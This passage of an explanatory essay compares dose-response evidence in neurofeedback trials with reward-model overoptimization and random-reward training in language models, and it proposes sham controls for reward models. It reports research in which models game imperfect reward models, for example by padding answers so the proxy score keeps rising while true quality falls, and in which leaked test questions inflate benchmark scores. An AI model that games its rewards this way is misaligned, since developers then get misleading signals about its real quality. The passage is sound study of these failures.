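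Researchers can create the same problem themselves. In *Optimizing Session Frequency in EEG Biofeedback*, Markiel, Skalski and colleagues (2026) gave 24 judo athletes 15 five-minute sessions, either daily, every other day or every third day. They report a robust dose-response relationship, with the best results from daily training. But they had already sorted the athletes into high, medium and low responders by muscle activity, strength and EEG. All the high responders trained daily, and all the low responders trained every third day. They call the study randomised, but this allocation was not random. The daily group may have done best because it contained the high responders.

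Random assignment removes this problem if researchers analyse everyone in their assigned group, including people who stop early. A higher dose also takes longer. At two sessions a week, 30 sessions take 15 weeks and 10 take five, so the children with the higher dose will be older when they finish. One solution is to give everybody the same number of visits and vary how many include real feedback.

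The German trial of adults with ADHD gave one neurofeedback group real feedback throughout and switched the other from sham to real feedback halfway. The switch weakened the comparison with sham but allowed a good comparison of two doses. The group that received twice as much real feedback did no better than the other.

Few trials randomise the dose, partly because a good test needs so many people. A trial needs about 780 children to reliably detect a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations over a sham. It needs four groups of about 780, or roughly 3,100 children, to detect a benefit that grows by 0.2 between a low dose and a high one. That is more people than took part in all the trials Westwood and colleagues pooled.

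### The number, length and spacing of sessions

Most of the evidence on dose therefore comes from comparing trials with one another. A meta-regression can test, for example, whether trials with more sessions tend to report larger improvements. *Clinical and Experimental Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Neurofeedback in ADHD* (Bussalb, Congedo and colleagues, 2019) reports a meta-regression of 33 trials. The analysts didn't know the names of the factors until they had settled on their methods, a sensible precaution in a study led from a neurofeedback company, Mensia Technologies.

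The analysis used a standard weighted regression, a regression that drops weak predictors (LASSO), and a decision tree that repeatedly splits the results into groups. The three methods agreed on little.

| Feature of the training | Weighted regression | LASSO | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sessions | More improvement | No effect | More improvement |
| Longer sessions | More improvement | No effect | No effect |
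| More weeks of treatment | Less improvement | Less improvement | Less improvement |
| More sessions per week | No clear effect | Slightly more improvement | More improvement |

Only the number of weeks gave a consistent result, and longer courses had worse outcomes. Bussalb and colleagues suggest that children may lose interest in a long course, or that frequent sessions work better than widely spaced ones.

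The results for sessions and weeks are hard to separate, because a course with more sessions usually lasts longer. In the weighted regression, the benefit of more sessions (0.36 on a standardised scale) almost exactly cancels the harm of more weeks (0.35). A clinic that extends a course at the usual pace adds both sessions and weeks, so this model predicts little change in the result.

More seriously, the analysis used the improvement within each neurofeedback group without subtracting the improvement in a control group. If encouragement from a trainer helps children, and more sessions bring more encouragement, this method will find a dose-response relationship even when the feedback does nothing. Only two results came from courses of 20 sessions or fewer, so the data also provide little evidence about low doses.

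A small pilot trial by Arnold and colleagues comes closer to a proper test. It compared neurofeedback with a sham after 12 sessions and again after 40. The advantage of neurofeedback was smaller after 40 sessions, which Bussalb and colleagues call unexpected in their update of an earlier meta-analysis. With only 26 children in the neurofeedback group, the drop could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the benefit builds up with more sessions.

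Chiu, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Surface electroencephalographic neurofeedback improves sustained attention in ADHD*, pooled 14 randomised trials that used laboratory tests of attention. The average benefit was 0.24 standard deviations with one session a week, 0.14 with two and 0.62 with three or more. They conclude that three a week worked best and report a significant difference between the schedules (p = .03). But the estimates and intervals in their table imply a p-value of about .38, so the differences may well be due to chance. The number of weeks of treatment made no detectable difference.

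The schedules also differed in how well the trials controlled for expectations. The twice-a-week group included the large German trial, which used a sham and found no benefit. In the two trials that kept participants from knowing their treatment, the average benefit was 0.05, compared with 0.35 in the other 12. A difference between schedules may therefore reflect how well the trials were blinded rather than how often participants trained.

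Westwood and colleagues, who had the largest set of trials, tested whether the results depended on age, medication, publication year or risk of bias, but they did not test whether the results depended on the number of sessions.

The pattern is no clearer outside ADHD. *The Effect of EEG Neurofeedback Training on Sport Performance* reports an average benefit of 1.08 standard deviations in studies with fewer than three sessions, 0.53 with three to eight, and 0.61 with more than eight. The differences are not significant, and the shortest courses mostly used a different kind of training in precision sports, so these figures don't show that fewer sessions work better. Another review, *The effects of biofeedback training on athletes’ mental health and performance*, describes its findings on dose as exploratory and calls for randomised trials that vary the length, frequency and duration of training.

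Training in a brain scanner is expensive, so courses are short. Fede, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *A Guide to Literature Informed Decisions*, found a median of two sessions across 146 fMRI studies, and 62 studies used just one. In one study, a third session did not improve schizophrenia patients' control of their brain activity. In another, older adults did not improve after the first session. Neither study was designed to find the best amount of training, which Fede and colleagues conclude is still unknown.

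Neurofeedback may still have a dose-response relationship that these studies were too small or too poorly controlled to find. But the existing evidence on dose doesn't show that the feedback itself works.

### Measuring distance from the starting model

The effect of more training is much easier to study in language models than in neurofeedback participants. Researchers can save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training and give every copy the same test. No data are lost to dropout, and all the copies come from the same starting model.

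The number of training steps is the closest equivalent to the number of sessions. But steps can be large or small, so researchers often measure how far the model has moved from its starting point. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For a given prompt, it is

KL = Σ p(y) × log( p(y) / q(y) )

where p(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, q(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Researchers then average the result over many prompts.

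Suppose the starting model gives a short answer to a question half the time and a long answer the other half. After training, it gives the long answer 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If training had changed nothing, the divergence would be zero. Developers commonly add a penalty to keep a model near its starting point, and this penalty is usually a multiple of the KL divergence.

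KL divergence measures how much a model's answers have changed, whether or not the change was useful. A model that switched from American to British spelling would move away from its starting point without getting better or worse at mathematics. A child can sit through 40 neurofeedback sessions without changing at all, so KL divergence is in this respect closer to a measure of how much someone has learned than to a count of sessions.

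### The experiment with a stand-in for human judgement

The best-known dose-response curves for reward models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI. They studied how the true quality of answers changes as a model trains against an imperfect reward model. Having people judge answers at every dose would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, which they called "gold" scores, as the truth.

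The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used these labels to train much smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A small model's score was the proxy signal, and the gold score stood in for the target state. The researchers optimised against the small model and tracked the gold score throughout.

They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the starting model writes n answers to a question and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it does change which answers come out, so it has a KL divergence too:

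KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is zero when n = 1, because there is only one answer to choose from. It is about 5.9 with 1,000 answers and about 10 with 60,000.

In both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fitted the gold score well if they measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence:

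best-of-n: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. A larger α means a faster initial improvement, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the model could train against them for longer before the gold score fell. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

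The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

### Finding the peak

The formulas give the best dose. For best-of-n, the gold gain peaks when its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gold gain is α²/(4β).

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. The table also assumes that the proxy score rises linearly, by 1.2 points per unit of distance, though in the experiment the rise was only roughly linear.

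| Distance d | KL divergence | Answers per question | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 4.8 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers gives no better result than choosing from six, although the proxy score is three times as high. By the last row, the real improvement is gone.

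For reinforcement learning, the gold gain peaks when log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, also invented, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, where the KL divergence is about 20 and the gold gain is about 1.8. In the real experiment, too, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or decline. A divergence of 10 may therefore be far too much with one method and modest with the other, so it makes sense to compare doses only within a method.

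Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the effect of dividing the training into k equal stages and training a new reward model on fresh judgements before each. Under some simplifying assumptions, this adds β × d × log k to the gold score. They did not test the prediction, but if it holds, replacing the proxy signal periodically could raise the gold score substantially.

The usual KL penalty affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping the training early. Training with the penalty gave a higher proxy score at any given distance from the starting model, but no better gold score. The researchers warn that other training settings might give a different result.

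### Why the gold score turns down

The target can keep improving even when the reward model is imperfect. Suppose each proxy score is the answer's true quality plus some random error. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will probably be good, but error will probably have raised its score too. If quality and error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, then on average half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality, so the target improves more slowly than the proxy but does not get worse.

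The decline needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues think it happens because the model starts to produce answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers are better on average in the training data, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and it keeps doing so when the answers are already far too long. Wang and colleagues give much the same account in their survey of reward hacking.

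One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the reward model scored "A sponge" highest, which is correct. Among 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, though that answer's gold score was much lower than the sponge's. Among 30,000, the highest-scoring answer was about a pothole. The gold model, which was supposed to provide the true scores, also wrongly rated the pothole above the sponge, at 0.55 to 0.48.

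A single question is weak evidence, and the smooth curves appear only when researchers average over many questions. But the gold model is an imperfect judge, as the pothole example illustrates. The experiment measures the gap between a small reward model and the larger gold model, and the gap between the gold model and what people want is additional.

### Later work on the curves

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which are very weak by today's standards. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for models that can actively manipulate the evaluator. Later studies have tested the general pattern in other settings.

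Some methods train a model directly on people's choices between answers, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements of which answer is better replace the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so length is probably not the only cause.

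Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the best dose depends on the amount of preference data. They call the number of comparisons M and the largest KL divergence allowed K. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√( the smaller of log M and K )

If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of n random answers beats the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations when n is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't produce a larger gain than picking the best of those. The limit on KL divergence, K, restricts how strongly the model can favour any answer, and K takes the place of log n in the formula. The tighter of these two limits determines the largest possible gain.

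More data therefore raises the ceiling, but slowly. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. The formula also suggests that developers should let the KL divergence, K, grow with log M, so K could rise by about 2.3 with ten times as much preference data.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each reward model, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. These values closely followed √(log M), which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the main point that returns to data diminish quickly. The fit was a little worse when the labels contained errors, as human labels do.

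The theory explains why progress stops, but not why the gold score falls. Its proof assumes a reward model that makes the best possible use of the comparisons. Optimising harder against such a model would eventually stop helping, but on average it would never do harm. The fall in real experiments must come from reward models that are confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers. The team tested best-of-n and a related way of reweighting answers, and left human preferences and training the language model itself to future work.

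### When to measure the target

The Hong Kong neurofeedback trial and the reward-model experiments show two different ways a proxy can improve without a matching improvement in the target. In Hong Kong, real feedback raised the children's brain signal much more than the sham did, but symptoms improved by the same amount in both groups. If the trained signal has no influence on symptoms, the difference in symptom improvement between the groups should be about zero after two sessions, eight or 80. A trial could then test for a difference after any number of sessions, provided that enough children took part and the signal had already changed.

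When the gold score rises and then falls with further training, the result of a test depends on when it is run. Suppose a developer tests the model from the worked example at d = 1. The proxy score is up by 1.2 and the gold score by 0.75, so the training has worked so far. If the developer concludes that the reward model is trustworthy and continues training to d = 4, the gold gain disappears while the proxy gain quadruples.

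Gaming can also begin well before the gold score peaks. Between d = 1 and d = 2, the proxy score rises by 1.2 points and the gold score by only 0.25. The model may already be learning bad habits that raise its proxy score, such as padding its answers, while real improvements elsewhere still outweigh them. The gold score keeps rising until the losses match the gains, so a single measurement before the peak can miss the gaming.

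A single measurement after the peak can mislead too. At d = 3 the gold gain is 0.75, the same as at d = 1. A developer who saw only that figure could not tell whether to train longer or go back to an earlier copy. With measurements at several doses, the developer would see the gain level off and then fall, and could keep a copy from near the peak. This requires a measure of quality that the training has not been optimising.

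Neurofeedback trials usually measure symptoms only before the first session and after the last, so they could miss a benefit that appeared and then faded. In the pilot trial, the advantage was smaller after 40 sessions than after 12, which is compatible with such a benefit, but chance explains it just as well. Rating symptoms every ten sessions in both arms would take little time compared with the training.

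## Why can a language model improve when its rewards are random?

Testing saved copies of a model shows when its real gains level off, but not how much of the gain came from the information in the rewards. One way to find out is to train another copy on a *random reward*, which is assigned by chance, regardless of the answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that such a copy can improve almost as much as one trained on correct rewards, even though a random reward seems equivalent to sham feedback and should teach the model nothing.

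The researchers started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained copies of it that differed only in the rule for giving rewards. Each copy wrote 16 answers to each training problem, and GRPO adjusted its weights after each batch. The researchers then tested the copies on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

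| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any final answer in a box | 13.8 |

The model improved when 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers earned a reward at random, although the speed of improvement varied. It stayed the same only when no answer earned a reward.

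Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved later and less than the larger one. An explanation therefore has to explain why one model gained a lot and others did not.

### Why the average push is zero

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in the direction that raises its average reward. The policy-gradient formula gives that direction:

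gradient = E[ r × ∇ log π(y) ]

Here y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the model gives it, and r is its reward. The term ∇ log π(y) is the change in the weights that makes y more likely, and E means the average over the answers the model writes. Each answer changes the weights in the direction that makes that answer more likely, and the reward sets the size of the change.

If r does not depend on y, the average splits into two factors:

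E[ r × ∇ log π(y) ] = E[r] × E[ ∇ log π(y) ]

The second factor is always zero:

E[ ∇ log π(y) ] = Σ π(y) × ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The last steps work because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the model's weights are. Training cannot make every answer more likely at once, so updates based on rewards that don't depend on the content of the answers cancel out on average.

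GRPO replaces r with the advantage A, the reward relative to the rest of the group, but the result is the same. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are right and coin flips reward eight of them at random. On average, six right answers and two wrong ones earn a reward, and the same numbers of each go unrewarded. As Shao and colleagues point out, GRPO discourages the unrewarded answers as strongly as it encourages the rewarded ones, so the fact that most rewarded answers are right doesn't explain why random rewards work.

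This proof concerns the average over all possible coin flips, but a real training run uses only one sequence of them. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that the random pushes average zero but vary in size and direction, by an amount that depends on the model and the prompts. Individual runs therefore move away from the starting point.

Random changes to a model's weights can shift its average accuracy even when the changes average zero. Suppose accuracy depends on a single number z through the curve 1 / (1 + e^−z). A model at z = −2 gets 12% of problems right. A random step of 1 up or down takes it to 27% or 5%, which average 16%, a gain of about 4 points. A model at z = 2 gets 88% right, and the same step takes it to 95% or 73%, which average 84%, a loss of about 4 points. A real model has billions of weights, so this example only illustrates how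 a gain is possible.

### How clipping can give the noise a direction

GRPO also has a feature that breaks the proof. Shao and colleagues collected 1,024 answers at a time and made eight updates from each collection, so by the later updates the model was no longer quite the one that had written the answers. To stop it from moving too far, GRPO limits how much each token can contribute:

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

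Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. If ρ falls outside the range set by ε, the clip function replaces it with the nearer limit. The usual ε of 0.2 gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

Rewards raise a token's probability and penalties lower it. Once the probability has risen or fallen by more than 20%, rewards or penalties that would push it further in that direction have no effect, but those that would push it back still work. Random rewards and penalties therefore stop cancelling out beyond that point.

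| Probability when the model wrote the token | Only rewards count below | Only penalties count above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

Once a token's probability rises past its upper clipping limit, only penalties count. A token that starts at 0.85 never gets that far, because its probability cannot exceed 1, so clipping can only push it up. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches its limit after a tiny increase. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write, even when the rewards carry no information.

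*Spurious Rewards* tested this by switching clipping off. With clipping, random rewards improved the model by about 21 points. Without it, there was no reliable improvement, though a few runs still reached high scores by chance. The test was imperfect because two of the three ways of removing clipping also trained the model with only one-eighth as many updates. The paper's 2026 conference version still gives clipping as its main explanation.

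Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment on the same model and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculated that it contributed at least 17 times less than the ordinary random pushes did.

The repeated runs are stronger evidence than the calculation, which compares the sizes of two effects but ignores their directions. Random pushes largely cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total from a steady push grows in proportion to the number of updates. If clipping always pushed the same way, its total would catch up after about 290 (17²) updates, even with each push 17 times smaller. These training runs were at least that long, so clipping could still matter, but the successful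 runs without it show that it isn't necessary.

### A habit of solving problems in Python

Strengthening a model's existing tendencies improves its scores only if those tendencies help it answer correctly. Shao and colleagues found a plausible candidate in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In 65% of its answers to MATH-500, the model wrote a short Python program and predicted its output, although it couldn't run code. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28% of those it wrote in ordinary language. After training on random rewards, the share of answers with Python rose to as much as 95.6%.

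The increase in Python answers could explain roughly half of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. If accuracy within each type of answer had stayed the same, raising the share of Python answers to 95.6% would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 59.5%. The rest of the gain would have to come from higher accuracy within each type. This rough estimate also assumes that the problems the model had been solving in ordinary language were no harder than the others.

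Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly. When they made the untrained model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, its accuracy rose by 15 points. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. The Llama model had never written code for these problems before, so random rewards had no useful habit to strengthen. A version of OLMo trained on worked examples used code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code.

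This is good evidence of *elicitation*, which means making a model use more reliably an ability it already had. But Python explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they added the same condition to the reward for wrong answers, the model still improved on MATH-500. Training may also have reduced other bad habits, such as repetition, since rewarding the model just for not repeating itself also improved its scores.

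### Leaked test questions

Another possible explanation is that the model saw the test questions during training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete questions. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

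Given the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", a related Qwen model correctly completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and found the right answer, 7. Nobody could deduce that question from its first few words. Given the first 60% of each question in LiveMathBench, a problem set published after the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions and answered only 2% correctly.

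Leaked questions would be consistent with the clipping explanation, because a model that has memorised an answer tends to assign high probabilities to its tokens, and clipping favours high-probability tokens. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside Qwen models. After training on misleading rewards, the models predicted the answers more confidently but the questions less well. The researchers traced the retrieval of memorised solutions to layers 18 to 20 and found that later layers adapt the retrieved material for output.

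Wu and colleagues removed the leak by generating new arithmetic problems, each a random expression with five or ten operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most a small, temporary gain on the five-operation problems. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones quickly ruined the model's performance.

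Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from memory. The clean test supports this conclusion, but it changed more than whether the problems had leaked. It used long calculations with many decimal places, whereas MATH-500 has word problems and geometry. The correct reward also gave partial credit for close answers, while the random reward was all or nothing.

The first version of the paper also plots only two runs with random rewards. Results vary so much between runs that two failures are weak evidence. If one run in four succeeded, two runs would both fail 56% of the time.

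Shao and colleagues also tested models on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American competition, whose questions are newer than all the models they studied. On the 2024 edition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, correct rewards clearly did better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is between one and two questions. Leaked questions could explain this result, but so could an unfamiliar style of problem.

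### Do stronger models suffer less from random rewards?

Chen and colleagues doubt that leaked test questions explain all the gains, because they also found gains in a version of Llama trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed at around step 150 when the updates became too large. It also improved with clipping, and did not collapse. The smaller Qwen mathematics model, whose training data may also have included the test questions, did not improve in the same way.

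This shows that the effect is not limited to Qwen. It is weaker evidence against leaks, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge signs that both the original Llama model and the stronger model that taught it were trained on MATH-500.

The researchers also examined a popular theory about *entropy*, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers. A model with low entropy nearly always gives the same few answers. Some earlier studies had found that reducing entropy improves reasoning, and clipping reduces entropy. But in these experiments accuracy rose both when entropy fell and when it increased. Concentrating on its most likely answers helps a model only if those answers tend to be right. When the researchers switched to harder training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving.

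Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. Suppose a model writes G answers to a problem and n of them are right. Correct rewards give the right answers a total push, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, of

n × (G − n) / G

Chen and colleagues define the damage as the part of this push that random rewards do not provide. With 16 answers, the expected damage is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. The expected damage is therefore smaller for a strong model, and its training should be smoother, as the researchers saw.

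However, the formula can explain why some runs are steadier than others, but not why they improve. The expected damage exactly equals the push that correct rewards would have given the right answers, so the net push towards those answers is zero on average, as the policy-gradient proof requires. A strong model loses less because correct rewards would have helped it less, not because random rewards favour its right answers. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model with two right answers out of 16 suffers the same expected damage as one with 14.

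### How good was the model before training?

A gain also depends on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Shao and colleagues, and compared the papers' scores for untrained models with official figures and standardised evaluations. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under a proper evaluation.

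The prompt partly explains the improvement. The official chat template for Qwen models wraps each question in markers that show who is speaking, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not yet been trained to hold conversations. In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues reported that the template lowered the model's accuracy by 21.6 points, almost exactly the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues found that even a passage of meaningless placeholder Latin in the prompt raised the untrained model's score.

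| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained, default prompt | 49.4% |
| Untrained, prompt that only announces a mathematics problem | 55.8% |
| Untrained, answer begins by announcing Python | 64.4% |
| Untrained, placeholder Latin | 68.8% |
| Untrained, no chat template (Wu and colleagues) | 72.2% |
| Trained on random rewards, default prompt | 70.8% |
| Trained on correct rewards, default prompt | 78.5% |

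Training with random rewards raised the model's score to about the level it could already reach with a different prompt. Correct rewards raised it about 6 points further. The comparison slightly favors the untrained model, because picking the best score from many prompts partly selects for luck.

The low starting score affects how the gain should be interpreted, but it does not explain what caused it. The model scored 49.4% before training and 70.8% after, both with the same default prompt, so something in the training taught it to handle that prompt better. Chandak and colleagues would call this learning the format of the test.

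*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect rewards, lists leaked questions, model strength and habits amplified by clipping as competing explanations. It considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are also compatible. Training could drift at random, clipping could push the drift towards familiar answers, and those answers could be right because of a useful habit, a leaked solution or both.

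### The same answers and rewards, with different results

Mao and colleagues separated the model's contribution from that of its answers. They used OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers have published copies from many points in its training. One copy came from the end of pre-training on a broad collection of text, mostly from the web. The other came from shortly afterwards, early in mid-training on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection that included mathematics problems.

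Each copy wrote answers to arithmetic word problems, and coin flips assigned the rewards. Both copies then trained on the same answers with the same rewards. The team repeated this 16 times for each combination and tested the copies on 200 other problems.

| Copy that wrote the answers | Copy that trained on them | Accuracy before | Mean gain, in points | Accuracy after, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
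| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pre-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

When both copies trained on the answers from early mid-training, the older copy gained 2.9 points on average and the newer one gained 13.7. The same number of wrong answers earned a reward by luck in both cases, so that number cannot explain the difference. Something about the newer copy made it respond more to the same training.

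The best runs give a misleading impression of how much models improve with random rewards. In the second row, one run climbed from 13.5% to 80%, a gain of 66.5 points. The mean gain over all 16 runs was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. The gains in the last row were spread across more runs, and without the best run the mean gain would still have been almost 12 points.

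In another experiment, each copy trained on its own answers as it produced them. Four runs used correct rewards and eight used random ones. Very early in pre-training, neither reward helped. At the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by 4.3 points. Early in mid-training, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points.

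Four of the eight runs behind that last average finished between 59% and 77.5%, so the other four together gained little or nothing. The 12 later copies, from mid-training, were no more reliable. The average effect of random rewards on them ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points in only three. Random rewards can produce large gains in OLMo, but they usually don't. This may be why Shao and colleagues, who tested only two OLMo models and used harder problems, saw no benefit.

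Leaked questions probably don't explain the improvement, because the team generated the problems itself. Familiarity with this type of problem is a more plausible explanation, since the mid-training text included many similar ones.

### Training on problems that make no sense

The prompts also mattered. Mao and colleagues trained the OLMo copy from the end of mid-training on problems whose text they had replaced with random tokens. They kept the instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line. The problems had no right answer, so the rewards were meaningless. Accuracy on real arithmetic problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs.

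When the researchers also removed the instruction, leaving only random tokens in the prompt, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every test in every run. The 68.5% is again the best run's result, so it is weak evidence of the typical gain, but no run without the instruction came near it. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

Mao and colleagues also describe an experiment by Clay and colleagues (2026) in which random rewards improved a Qwen mathematics model when it trained on mathematics prompts. When it trained on prompts from ordinary conversations, its MATH score barely changed and its score on another competition fell. The instruction seems to bring out a method, such as reasoning in steps and finishing with a number, which random updates then sometimes make more reliable. The model cannot have learned any arithmetic facts from the meaningless problems.

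### What the gain from random rewards measures

Mao and colleagues use these results to define *reachability*, the best average score a model can reach from its current state with a given budget and set of permitted training methods. Two models with the same current score can differ greatly in reachability. For example, two OLMo copies that both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

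Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Replacing the answer key with a wrong one would not change the coin flips, the updates or the final model. Random-reward training is therefore allowed under rules that forbid such information, and its average gain is a minimum estimate of what a model can achieve under those rules.

The guarantee applies to the average over runs but not to the best run, because identifying the best run requires the answer key. Choosing among eight runs adds at most three bits of information, since three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one of eight. In the OLMo experiment, that little information could be enough to pick a run that gained more than 60 points over one that gained nothing.

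A random reward removes information about correctness but leaves everything else in place, including the task instruction, the model's own answers, the quirks of the algorithm and a good deal of chance, so the model can still improve. Children in the sham arm of the trial by Arnold and colleagues also improved, by about 1.5 standard deviations. In both cases, the control shows how much change happens without the ingredient under test.

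The gain from rewards based on correctness, minus the gain from random rewards, estimates how much the information about correctness added. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the difference is 29.1 − 21.4, or 7.7 points. For OLMo at the end of pre-training, it is 79.5 − 4.3, or 75.2 points on the arithmetic problems. A developer cannot apply one model's random-reward result to another model, or even to a later version of the same model.

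The subtraction also assumes that the two effects are additive. If correct rewards and random rewards both begin by teaching Qwen to use its Python habit, the 7.7 points may understate what correct rewards would have achieved in a model that had already mastered it. Shao and colleagues saw a hint of this. With correct rewards, the share of answers containing Python rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language, which did not happen with random rewards. It is a separate question whether correct rewards taught the model something new or only made its existing abilities more reliable. Researchers study that by giving each model many attempts at every problem, a measure called pass@k.

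Coin flips also don't match the timing and frequency of the rewards that the other copy earns, whereas a yoked copy's rewards would. Even so, they are easy to add, and the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends them as a routine check on new training methods. The check needs several runs per model, with the mean and spread reported. A single random-reward run of the early mid-training OLMo copy would have been about equally likely to show a gain of more than 45 points or almost no gain.

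## What would a proper sham arm for a reward model look like?

A sham arm would train a copy of the starting model on the same prompts as the active arm, with the same algorithm and number of updates, but its rewards would not depend on how good its answers were. Assigning rewards by coin flip is the simplest way to do this, but it leaves other differences between the arms, which several alternative designs reduce.

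### Breaking the link between answer and score

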